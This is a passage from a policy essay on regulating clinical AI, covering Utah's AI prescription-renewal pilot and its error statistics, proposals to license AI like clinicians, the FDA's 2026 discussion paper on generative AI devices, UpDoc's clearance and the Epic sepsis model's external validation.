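The number of patients matters too. Suppose physicians review 250 renewals in one class of drug and find no errors. If the true error rate were 1.2%, the chance of that result would be about 5% (0.988^250, assuming the cases are independent). So at the usual 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, or about 120 errors in 10,000 renewals.

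If the 250 patients are spread over all the drugs, as in the agreement, the assurance is much weaker. The list has at least nine classes of drug, so an even spread would put about 28 patients in each. Finding no errors in 28 cases is compatible with an error rate of about 10%.

Both calculations assume that the reviewers notice every error. If they caught only 60% of errors, as in the earlier illustration of human review, the true error rate in one class could be 2% even if 250 reviews found no errors.

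Completing phase two with no errors would lower the limit for all drugs combined to 3/1,250, or 0.24%, but only if the AI stayed the same throughout. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests where physicians found it too cautious. Tuning changes how the AI handles the borderline decisions that the earlier reviews covered, so the count for the affected drugs should start again.

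### The first five months

In May the state published a data sheet on the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. They considered 69% of the referrals appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

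The 91% therefore leaves out the requests that the AI referred. Nine per cent of 72 is 6.5, so physicians initially disputed six or seven renewals per 100 requests, not nine. A second physician then looked at the disputed renewals and usually sided with the AI. According to Fierce Healthcare, at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. If this percentage also refers to recommended renewals, the results per 100 requests look like this:

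| Result | Per 100 requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommends renewal, first physician agrees | 66 |
| AI recommends renewal, only the second physician agrees | 4 |
| AI recommends renewal, neither physician agrees | 2 |
| AI refers the case, physician agrees | 19 |
| AI refers the case, physician finds this too cautious | 9 |

A request for more information doesn't mean the renewal would have harmed the patient. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's pilot page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated the risk in the disputed cases as minor to moderate at most. But without a reviewer, all six or seven disputed renewals would have gone straight to the pharmacy. Outside security testing found potential weaknesses under deliberate misuse, though the office concluded that the safeguards make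 harm to typical users unlikely.

The 97% is less reassuring than it looks because the second physician saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so the extra check could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. A fair check would also give the second physician a random sample of the renewals that the first had approved. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. That would be good evidence if physicians had judged the same cases independently, but the slides don't explain the method of comparison.

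The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, and they judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. They could catch a bad inference from the patient's answers, but they couldn't know about a fact the patient never mentioned. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the medical board, raised this problem at its May meeting. Participants in the Oxford trial often left out important facts, and a patient who wants a quick refill has some reason not to mention a new symptom. A reviewer who sees the AI's recommendation first is also at risk of automation bias.

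TechTarget and Fierce Healthcare report percentages without the number of requests, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. If the 91% came from 250 recommended renewals, its 95% confidence interval would be about 87% to 94%. With 50 renewals, it would be about 80% to 96%.

Doctronic's application to the state had cited a higher figure, 99.2%, from a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth cases. This was the share of cases in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's. The leading diagnosis matched in only 81%. Both of Doctronic's founders, Oskowitz and Matt Pavelle, were among the study's authors. Urgent care mostly deals with new complaints, whereas a renewal requires deciding whether a long-standing treatment is still right. The 99.2% figure was therefore not good evidence about renewals, and the difference between it and the 91% does not show that the AI got worse.

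### The medical board and the state

The Utah Medical Licensing Board learned of the pilot after it had gone live. On 20 April, 11 of its 14 members asked the state in a letter to suspend the pilot immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They argued that every refill requires a clinical decision about the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. They warned that patients who keep refilling without an assessment can stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

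The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that a physician was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot was already operating at the standard of care. It added that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the office could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. It also objected that the board had written its letter outside a public meeting. The board addressed this objection on 21 May, when those present unanimously ratified the letter, according to the minutes (Utah Medical Board, 2026).

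The state's reply defends phase one well, but it can't justify the later phases, because it relies on a review that those phases would first postpone and then mostly remove.

The board had reason to complain about how the pilot began. In July, Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that five AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversaw it. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Smith described officials as telling the board that the pilot was going ahead "and no, you don't have a say in it". The office has since formed a joint working group with the board, and a network of clinicians now reviews new proposals.

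The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine physicians and students, wrote to the board in June to support stronger safeguards. It objected to renewing prescriptions without a physician's review at the time, and argued that agreement rates alone do not establish safety. The five-month figures support this argument, since a physician and an AI system working from the same incomplete history can agree and both be wrong.

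Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that Utah was in effect "giving something that is not human a medical license". He doesn't oppose AI prescribing, but thinks an AI should first meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors, who train for years and pass a series of exams.

The health law scholar Michelle Mello takes a middle position. In Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, she says that the pilot deserves thoughtful consideration because access is a real problem. She also points out that patients who stop coming in for renewals miss a chance to receive preventive care. The original prescriber may not know that they have stopped, since Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that this physician may not be told about the renewal.

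Mello also criticised Doctronic's terms of service, which said the company could not be held liable for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May the office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot. The slides for the board list updated liability terms and the removal of one drug among the changes.

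### The argument from access

The state justifies the pilot by arguing that people are harmed when they run out of medicine. All but five Utah counties are short of primary care physicians in at least some areas, and a new patient may wait weeks or months for an appointment. The office cites an estimate that failure to take prescribed medicines is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States.

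Faster renewals could prevent only some of those deaths, because the estimate covers every reason for not taking a medicine, including side effects and forgetting. Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, and even that share includes people who can't afford the drug.

The office's comparison with ordinary practice is a better argument. Covering physicians often approve refills from a queue with little individual review. Utah pharmacists may already give an emergency refill, typically for 30 days, without the prescriber's approval. Holding Doctronic to a standard that human prescribers don't meet would be unfair, and could leave some patients with no medicine at all. But the office concedes that the comparison is imperfect. A pharmacist may know the patient, an emergency physician can examine her, and a full history matters most in the long-term treatment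 of chronic disease.

Much of the argument about access supports the online service itself, which patients can already use with a physician checking each renewal. Ending that check improves access only if waiting for the physician delays treatment, or if paying physicians would make the service too expensive or too small. The pilot could measure both, but after three months the office wrote that it had no robust evidence of benefits yet because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

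### The FDA's position

Utah's waiver doesn't bind the FDA, but the agency has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The consumer group Public Citizen (2026), which backed the board's call for suspension, cites legal scholars who think that software that prescribes on its own is probably a medical device.

That seems plausible. The federal exemption for decision support covers tools that help a health professional decide, but in phase three most renewals would involve no prescribing professional. If the FDA does not intervene, Doctronic could reach that phase without a federal safety review.

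### What would justify less review

Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, regards the lack of proof that AI tools work as the industry's biggest obstacle. In *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*, Hughes (2026) discusses with him whether state programmes could supply that proof. Utah's programme could, but it would need to report more than agreement rates.

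The state would need to publish the number of patients, requests and renewals for each drug, along with the reason for each disagreement and its severity. Public Citizen also wants records kept of what the AI relied on, what it recommended and how the clinician responded, so that investigators can reconstruct a bad decision. The state should publish the pass mark before the results. To be 95% confident that serious errors occur in fewer than one renewal in 1,000, it would need about 3,000 reviewed renewals without a serious error. That is more than twice as many as the first two phases would supply at one renewal per patient.

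The reviewers should not work for Doctronic. They should decide each case from the patient's full health record before seeing the AI's recommendation, and judge a random sample of ordinary renewals by physicians the same way. That would answer the state's point about usual care by showing whether the AI makes more mistakes than a physician working through a queue. The office has started an independent review, but the value of that review will depend largely on whether the reviewers see more than Doctronic's own summaries.

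It also matters whether patients later needed emergency care, had an abnormal blood test, stopped the drug or missed doses. The state could learn most by randomly choosing half of the renewals that the AI recommends to wait for a physician. The other half would go to the pharmacy at once, and a physician would check them the same day, while staff could still phone the patient. This would show how much delay the review causes and how many bad renewals it stops.

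Phase three would be a poor time to start looking for errors because physicians would check only a sample of renewals. If Doctronic renewed 1,000 prescriptions a month and physicians checked 5%, they would read 50. An error that affects one renewal in 100 would have a 61% chance of not appearing in that month's sample, even though about ten patients would have received a faulty renewal.

In October Utah added three pilots to the programme, covering first prescriptions for acne, further prescription refills, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). All three could eventually operate without human review, according to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026). *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports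 that this time the state announced outside evaluators along with the pilots. A renewal relies on an earlier prescriber's diagnosis, but a first prescription needs a new one, so even excellent results from Doctronic would not show that an AI system can prescribe safely for a new patient with acne.

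## Licensing AI like a clinician, and the FDA's 2026 discussion paper

Eric Bressman compared Utah's pilot to giving a medical licence to something that is not human. He had already proposed a licence of that kind, with much stricter conditions. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025), which he wrote with Shachar, Stern and Ateev Mehrotra, argued that the United States should license generative AI in much the way it licenses physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Nine months later the FDA published a discussion paper that borrows part of the idea, taking exams and supervised practice from medical training, but does not propose a licence.

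The proposal to license AI like a clinician and the FDA's 2026 discussion paper both respond to the difficulty of overseeing generative products. The FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as medical devices, mostly for narrow tasks. A program that classifies lung lesions comes from one manufacturer, accepts one kind of image and gives one of a few answers, so the manufacturer can test most of what it will do before selling it. A generative product is harder to test this way because it accepts almost any question. One company may also supply the model, while a second adapts it and a third adds plug-ins. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, points out that nobody is then clearly accountable for the result.

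### How a licence would work

Under the scheme that Penn LDI summarises, a chatbot that tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take, for example, would first have to pass "AI national board examinations", which are technical tests of predefined competencies. It would then go through a "residency", a supervised pilot in a health system nationally accredited for such work.

The licence would then define a scope of practice, meaning which functions the AI may perform, for which patients and with how much autonomy. For example, it might let the chatbot adjust a dose a doctor has already prescribed, but not start anyone on insulin. Each hospital's AI committee would decide whether to allow the product, and could switch it off. The developer would rerun updated tests every year and report clinical results. A digital licensing board would receive complaints, and could put the system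 on probation, order changes or revoke the licence. It would also keep a public database of models it had disciplined.

Bressman and colleagues would ideally have a new federal board run the whole licensing scheme, but existing bodies could share the work. The FDA could assess products before sale, so that developers would not have to apply to 50 states, and state medical boards could handle discipline.

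The supervising clinician and the institution would be liable for harm when the AI's licence is restricted or its function is high-risk, while the developer would be liable when the AI works more independently on lower-risk tasks. Medical Dialogues' *From Software to Practitioner* adds that a clear division of liability would make it possible to insure clinical AI.

This is fair if the clinician really controls the outcome. But the doctors in the first Lahore trial did much worse when the model's advice was wrong, despite 20 hours of training. For the riskiest uses, the rule could hold a doctor responsible for a software error and give the developer less reason to prevent it. It would be better to hold responsible whoever could have prevented the error. The developer would then answer for a wrong dose calculation, and the clinic for ignoring an alert.

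According to CHLPI's *FDA approval for AI isn't working. What about medical licenses instead?*, published by a health law centre at Harvard, developers would get a licence for the base model, which would spare companies building on it from repeating the same tests. But the same model can behave very differently with different instructions, reference documents and safeguards, so a licence for the model would be weak evidence of how the insulin chatbot that patients use behaves.

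### The argument from clinician shortages

Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel endorsed licensing in *JAMA* in 2026, with a stronger emphasis on AI that works alone. Hodges (2026), in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, reproduces their opening argument that a tightening supply of physicians and growing demand for care create an urgent need for systems that make decisions without a clinician reviewing each case. They also argue that because such systems adapt and the decisions are risky, they need a licence based on continuing clinical evaluation. Penn LDI reports that the three consider licensing most important for AI that sets its own goals, plans the steps and carries them out unsupervised. A federal Office of Clinical AI Oversight would be in charge.

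The first step of the argument is weaker than the second. Supervised AI might make up some of the shortage of clinician time. If an appointment takes 15 minutes and checking the AI's work takes five, the same doctor can handle three times as many patients. Full autonomy becomes necessary only where checking takes nearly as long as doing the work, or where there is nobody to check. It is uncertain whether supervision saves time in practice. In Nairobi, visits took longer with AI Consult, although there the model was checking the clinician.

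Shortages are also local, but a national licence for autonomous practice would apply both in a city full of specialists and in a county with no doctor. A licensing board could limit autonomy to places or tasks where patients would otherwise wait too long, which the shortage argument would better support.

### A licence designed to speed entry

The Cicero Institute, a think tank that drafts bills for US state legislatures, supports licensing for a very different purpose, which is to help AI reach the market. Its *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) would classify systems by role (informational or autonomous) and by the condition they deal with (from preventive to critical). A Board of Autonomous Clinical Practice, made up of technologists and clinicians, would govern them. Any rule that restricts what AI may do, or limits entry to the market, would need a two-thirds vote.

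On a nine-member board, four members could therefore block a restriction that the other five wanted. The requirement covers only restrictions, so a bare majority could presumably loosen the rules. The requirement addresses a reasonable worry that clinicians on the board may want to protect their profession from competition. But it also applies when the board has good evidence that a system is harming patients. Strict rules on conflicts of interest would deal with protectionism more directly. The institute also offers a version of the bill with no governing board.

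The Cicero Institute's *Unleashing Clinical AI* makes the commercial case, with a plan to turn clinical AI into a "billable service". It describes a limit on non-economic damages, such as compensation for pain and suffering, for companies that follow the rules of a sandbox. The plan would also automatically recognise FDA-cleared software.

The *Clinical AI Services Act*, a related model bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), treats autonomous AI as a new class of health care provider and a professional service instead of a federally regulated device. A state cannot decide on its own that AI is exempt from device regulation, because a state licence would not bind the FDA, just as Utah's waiver does not. But if the FDA chose not to enforce federal device law, the state licence could be the only remaining check.

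GRIP's *AI firms push national licensing system amid clinical liability questions* reports that AI health companies are lobbying for a single federal licence, arguing that state-by-state approval slows innovation. Bressman and colleagues would also spare developers from applying separately in 50 states, but they would grant a licence only after exams and a supervised pilot. The Cicero bill puts more of the burden on whoever wants to restrict a system.

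### How far a model resembles a clinician

In a reply published alongside the licensing proposal in the same journal, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) call the proposal a "clever thought experiment" and like its flexibility. They accept that models make some errors that resemble human ones, such as gaps in knowledge and lapses of judgement. But they expect that some central regulation will be needed, because somebody must still look for a model's particular dangers before anyone uses it. They consider liability a "thorny question" and doubt whether bodies like medical boards would have the necessary expertise in AI.

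The comparison with clinicians is weakest where it relies on exams. An exam tests only a sample of what a doctor will meet, and that sample is informative because examiners can assume the candidates share a background. They have all spent years with patients, and a person who can manage kidney failure will almost certainly know not to replace table salt with sodium bromide. A model's abilities are much less even. In the test by Alaa and colleagues, GPT-4's success on exam questions barely predicted its success on the matching hospital records, so a model's passing an exam is weaker evidence that it can handle what the exam leaves out.

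The "residency" also differs from a medical one because a junior doctor learns from a supervisor's corrections, while a model improves only if the developer changes it. The changed model is then not quite the one tested in the exam. So the pilot would be more a test than a period of training, and the regulator would need a rule for which changes require the product to repeat the licensing process from the start.

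A doctor who is wrong about a drug may see 20 patients in a day, while a model with the same error could advise 20,000, and every hospital that uses the product will get that error. But the developer can correct every copy at once.

Personal liability is the hardest part of clinical licensing to apply to AI. Doctors have a reason to be careful because losing their licence means losing their livelihood. A model has no livelihood to lose, so revoking its licence only takes revenue from the company, which can withdraw the product and apply again with its successor. In practice this resembles a product recall, which device law already provides for, so the penalty has to be large enough to matter to the company.

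Regulators can also test a model in ways they can't test a doctor. They can ask it the same question a thousand times, change one detail and ask again, or repeat the whole exam overnight. An annual test would be a strict requirement for a physician but is a lax one for software that may change every month. Defined scope, gradual autonomy and a public disciplinary record transfer well from medicine to AI, and the disciplinary record wouldn't require a licence.

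### What the FDA published

The FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* on 18 August 2026 and invited comments until 19 October. The agency says the discussion paper is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy. The paper leaves open whether existing law permits the approaches it discusses. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, thinks that the suggestions for testing devices before sale fit existing processes, but that some of the suggestions for monitoring them afterwards may need new powers.

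The FDA says the approach is inspired "at a high level" by how physicians are trained and evaluated. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that the FDA cites the article by Bergman and his co-authors and another by Bakul Patel of Google and David Blumenthal of Harvard. Craven (2026), in *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools*, reports that Patel and Blumenthal consider current device frameworks "ill equipped" for generative AI and want supervised practice and regular reassessment. Google develops models that such a framework would cover.

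Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the agency does not explain which generative functions count as devices. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) found that two popular language models readily gave the kind of decision support that would normally make software a device, although the FDA had authorised neither for that purpose. Unless the agency addresses such systems, its new tests may not cover the general chatbots that most of the public uses.

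### Two measures of risk

The FDA would place each function of a product on a grid. One axis describes what the software does, in four steps:

- It gives information without directing anyone, such as a risk score for a future cardiovascular event.
- It directs the user to act, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care.
- It acts under a clinician's supervision.
- It acts entirely on its own.

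The other axis describes the consequences of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) gives the agency's example of why both axes are necessary. Software that independently prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat poses less risk than software that independently orders clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, because a mistake with the stroke patient is much more dangerous.

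Information can also be risky. Innolitics reports that the FDA puts suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy near the bottom of the grid, and advice on adjusting long-acting insulin near the top. Advice to patients may rank higher than the same advice to professionals, because patients are less able to spot a mistake. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make an instruction less directive. The FDA would assess realistic conversations from start to finish, because a conversation can begin with general facts and end with an instruction.

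The grid is a sensible way to sort products, but developers can't yet tell from it what they would have to do. Covington notes that the FDA has not said how much evidence it would require for products in each region, or how the grid relates to the three existing risk classes for devices.

### Ten benchmarks for an insulin chatbot

The insulin chatbot would direct patients to act, and a wrong dose can kill, so it belongs in the upper part of the grid even if it never orders a prescription.

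For example, a woman with type 2 diabetes might inject 20 units of long-acting insulin every night. Her morning glucose has averaged 170 mg/dL, above her target of 80 to 130, and the chatbot is about to suggest 22 units. Then she mentions that she woke up sweating and shaking twice this week. Her glucose may be falling too low overnight, in which case a higher dose could be dangerous. The chatbot should now withhold the increase and direct her to a clinician.

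The FDA proposes ten elements for benchmarking, which here means testing the product in large numbers of cases without involving patients' care. Three concern safety, four clinical proficiency, two how well performance carries over to other conditions and people, and one the ability to act. The elements in this table are the FDA's, and the checks are illustrations:

| Element | What a test of the insulin chatbot could check |
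|---|---|
| Recognising danger and escalating | Does it react to the night-time symptoms without sending every patient to hospital? |
| Staying within scope | Does it refuse to dose a patient with type 1 diabetes who insists, but still answer legitimate questions? |
| Calibration and uncertainty | Does it admit that it cannot advise when the readings conflict? |
| Clinical knowledge | Does it know that steroid tablets can raise glucose? |
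| Gathering information | Does it ask about missed doses, meals and symptoms before suggesting a change? |
| Quantitative analysis | Does it convert units correctly and question a reading of 17 that should have been 170? |
| Communication | Can patients repeat the instruction correctly, and do they know when to doubt it? |
| Robustness | Does it give the same advice when the same facts come in different words or a different order? |
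| Performance in subgroups | Does it work for people with strong accents or limited literacy? |
| Acting safely | If it can update prescriptions, does it wait for approval and notice when an update fails? |

Crowell & Moring say the FDA does not expect every element to apply to every device. A chatbot that only talks would have little to demonstrate under the last element.

The FDA wants device companies to test the finished product as patients will use it, not just the underlying model. This avoids the main weakness of licensing the base model. Companies would set their methods and pass criteria in advance, and people independent of both the device company and the model's developer would judge the answers. Innolitics reports that the same independence requirement would apply to a language model used as a grader. The FDA also recognises that public benchmarks have problems with contamination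 and with scores already near the maximum.

These ten elements are better targets than a licensing exam, and several correspond to failures in the earlier trials. For example, GPT-4o's failure to ask how a headache began would count against it under information gathering. But the elements have no pass marks, so a developer could test all ten thoroughly and still not know whether one dangerous answer in 1,000 is acceptable.

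### Five ways to confirm the results

Benchmarks can't show how a product will work in ordinary care, so the FDA adds what it calls clinical confirmation. It lists five approaches, in order of increasing rigour and patient exposure. For the insulin chatbot, they could look like this:

1. In a retrospective evaluation, the developer gives the chatbot past glucose records and messages from a diabetes clinic, and compares its advice with what the patients needed.
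2. In a shadow deployment, the chatbot suggests doses for the clinic's current patients, hidden from the staff who set the real ones.
3. In standardised interactions, trained actors play patients. One might mention waking up shaky only if the chatbot asks about the night.
4. In clinician adjudication, specialists judge the chatbot's advice in real cases, sometimes without knowing whether it came from software or a colleague.
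5. In a prospective study, patients use the chatbot and researchers record low glucose, emergency visits and long-term control. Some of these studies would be randomised trials.

The FDA says it might not require a prospective study in every case. For a tool that drafts an explanation for a nurse to check, earlier stages may be enough. The insulin chatbot needs a prospective study because the first four approaches mainly establish whether the advice is good, and the Oxford trial showed how much can go wrong between good advice and the user's decision. An actor can test whether the chatbot asks the right question, but only real patients can show whether they understand and follow an instruction such as "do not increase your dose tonight".

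Someone must also decide how well a device has to perform. Where a question has no single correct answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or with a "median clinician in practice". If, for example, the median clinician gives unsafe dosing advice in 2% of cases and an expert panel in almost none, a chatbot that gives it in 1.5% would pass when compared with the median clinician and fail when compared with the panel. The median clinician is the fairer comparison for patients who would otherwise get ordinary care. The developer should still report every dangerous error, because two systems with the same error rate can make mistakes of very different severity.

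The agency concedes that these studies may not have the statistical power of traditional trials of effectiveness, and asks how large they should be.

### What UpDoc's clearance covered

A real product resembles the insulin chatbot, but sources disagree about what its clearance means. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the company UpDoc announced in June 2026 that the FDA had cleared what UpDoc describes as the first medical-device software with language models that talk to patients. Yet MedTech Dive wrote in September 2026 that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way, and Bressman has also said that the FDA had authorised no generative model.

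The FDA cleared UpDoc for adults with type 2 diabetes in a letter dated 23 December (FDA, 2025), but the letter and the attached summary never mention a language model. They describe an app in which patients can type or speak to an "UpDoc Agent" to record their glucose, meals, doses and symptoms. A clinician sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose targets and the rules for adjustment. Software then calculates each new dose from those rules alone.

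FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* confirms this separation. UpDoc may make certain changes without a new application, such as adding languages or insulin products, but every change must keep the dosing logic deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produce the same dose. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* finds the same design in UpDoc's patent, where a language model handles the conversation and a clinical algorithm calculates the dose.

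The FDA has cleared a product that, according to the company, contains a language model, but it has not cleared that model to choose a dose. The phrase "no generative AI device" is too broad if it means that no cleared product contains such a model, but UpDoc's clearance is not a precedent for a chatbot that makes its own treatment decisions.

UpDoc obtained clearance through the route for devices that are substantially equivalent to one already on the market, in this case an earlier insulin calculator called d-Nav. The company tested the software, its cybersecurity and whether patients and clinicians could use it safely, but did no clinical testing. That is defensible for a calculator that follows a doctor's rules, but the conversation with the patient adds a risk. If the software records "250" when the patient says "150", even a reliable calculation will start from the wrong number.

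UpDoc has safeguards against some of these errors. By default, an adjustment cannot exceed 20%, so a 20-unit dose could rise to at most 24 units in one step. If a patient reports a symptom that the clinician's plan does not cover, the system locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. The woman who woke up shaking would not get an automatic increase, provided the software recorded what she said. Under the discussion paper's approach, a developer would also have to test how well the software records what patients say, using different accents, wordings and long conversations.

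### Less proof before sale, more monitoring after it

The most important question in the discussion paper is whether the FDA should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" in return for more monitoring once a product is on sale. The paper describes three ways a manufacturer could monitor its product: repeating the benchmarks at intervals, having clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watching for drift, a decline in performance as the patients, data or model change. The agency also asks whether other AI systems could do some of this monitoring.

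Innolitics, which helps companies obtain clearance and has lobbied for this trade since 2024, calls it the paper's most important idea. It argues that a study done before sale tests only one version of a product in one group of patients, and can bankrupt a small company before it earns anything. Monitoring continues as the product changes and can reveal problems nobody thought to test for. In 2024, the firm asked the FDA whether repeating a test every night would be enough to detect a supplier changing its model without notice.

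There are strong reasons to monitor a chatbot after sale, but they don't show that monitoring can replace earlier tests. A problem found only after sale may already have harmed patients. By the arithmetic used for Utah's renewals, if the insulin chatbot gives no dangerous instruction in 3,000 test cases, the true rate could still be about 0.1%. If it gives none in 300 cases, the rate could be 1%. If 5,000 patients each receive one instruction a week, they will receive 20,000 in the first four weeks. Up to 20 of these could be dangerous if the chatbot passed the larger test, and up to 200 if it passed only the smaller one.

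A gradual launch would limit the damage. If only 250 patients used the chatbot for the first four weeks, they would receive 1,000 instructions, of which up to ten could be dangerous. The company could follow up with every patient before adding more. Accepting more uncertainty is therefore easier to defend when the FDA limits the number of users and can stop the expansion.

Monitoring must also be able to detect harm to patients. A clinician reading conversations will notice a bad instruction, but not that a patient collapsed after following it. For the insulin chatbot, the manufacturer would need to contact patients or obtain their glucose and hospital records. Hospitals could supply some of this information through their own checks, but many people would use the chatbot at home.

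Lenz notes that older FDA guidance already lets device makers use data collected after sale to answer some remaining questions about a device's effectiveness, but in her firm's experience, the agency has been reluctant to allow this. If it becomes more willing for generative AI, makers of other devices will probably ask for the same treatment.

### A confidential file on the underlying model

The company selling the insulin chatbot can test the finished product, but it may not know what text the underlying model was trained on, which medical errors the model's developer has already found, or when the developer plans to change the model.

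The FDA suggests a voluntary Foundation Model Device Master File. The model's developer would send information directly to the agency, which would keep it confidential. A device company could then refer to the file in its application, with the developer's permission. Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026) compares the developer to a gel capsule maker that may not want to share its recipe with a drug company but can let the FDA see it when the agency assesses a drug that uses the capsule.

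According to Innolitics, the FDA would like the file to cover the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, known failures in health care, results for different groups of patients, safeguards and the availability of audit logs, and to include a commitment to give notice of updates. Filing it would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device company would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

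The comparison with a capsule fails when the model changes. A capsule maker supplies a stable product, but a model's developer can replace a model that thousands of other products depend on. For such changes, the promise to announce updates matters more than the architecture, because notice would let the chatbot's maker repeat its benchmarks before patients received the new version. Otherwise, patients might be the first to encounter a new error. The FDA also asks what contracts and technical controls could protect device companies from these changes.

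Developers may have little reason to take part, and the FDA refers to their "limited incentive to disclose". A general-purpose developer earns most of its money outside medicine, and a file that describes medical failures could create legal and commercial risks. Device companies could create an incentive by buying only models with a file. If few developers respond, the agency could require device companies to obtain a minimum set of facts from their suppliers, starting with notice of changes. Because the file is confidential, it would help the FDA's reviewers but not a hospital choosing between two chatbots.

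### The comments and what may come next

*GenAI*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports more than 500 comments offering competing advice. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reports that patients, care providers and device companies responded.

Some of the disagreement is older than the FDA's discussion paper. After an FDA advisory meeting in November 2024, the device makers' association AdvaMed argued that the agency already had enough power over devices before and after sale (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*). The American College of Radiology replied that the approval routes needed updating for the new technology. These positions are partly compatible, since an agency can have enough legal power and still lack suitable tests.

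In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), which drew on the views of device manufacturers, foundation model providers and health systems, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the framework's two axes and calls them a "meaningful conceptual advance". The Chamber wants the FDA to use the grid they form to guide risk management and the evidence it expects. It also insists that the framework exclude software that doesn't meet the legal definition of a device.

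The Chamber mainly warns that poorly calibrated rules, whether too strict or too loose, could delay useful tools from reaching patients, discourage investment and give foreign competitors an advantage. It says underserved communities are among those who could benefit from the tools. Delay is a weak objection to some of the tests on the FDA's list, such as checking an insulin chatbot with past records and actors, because they would take little time compared with developing the product.

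In early November, the FDA was still planning to develop a policy on generative AI, according to Reuter's article. Covington expects formal policy to take months or years. The agency's earlier work on AI devices began with a discussion paper in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance came years later. The FDA moved faster on individual decisions. In 2020, it was accepting plans that let manufacturers make specified changes without a new application, before Congress had explicitly authorised them. The first standards for generative AI may likewise come from the evidence the FDA accepts for particular products. If so, its first decision on a model that chooses a treatment itself will matter more than its clearance of UpDoc.

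## Monitoring a model after a hospital adopts it

The FDA may let companies provide less evidence before sale if they monitor more afterwards, but its rules cover only medical devices. Software that drafts visit notes or discharge letters usually isn't a medical device. For such tools, the hospital is often best placed to notice when something goes wrong. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 77% of US hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier. Hospitals with at least one AI application had about nine of the 16 on the survey's list. The most common was software that drafts notes from recorded consultations.

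### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known warning about relying on a vendor's figures concerns an older kind of AI than language models. In 2018 Epic, which sells electronic health record systems, released a statistical model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals installed it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't. Guessing would give 0.5. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but it was 0.63 at Michigan. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays and still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. A patient who triggered an alert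 had a 12% chance of having sepsis.

The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes much of the gap to different definitions of sepsis and its onset. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model could therefore score well by recognising patients whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had acted. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that results from outside tests varied widely, from 0.47 to 0.83.

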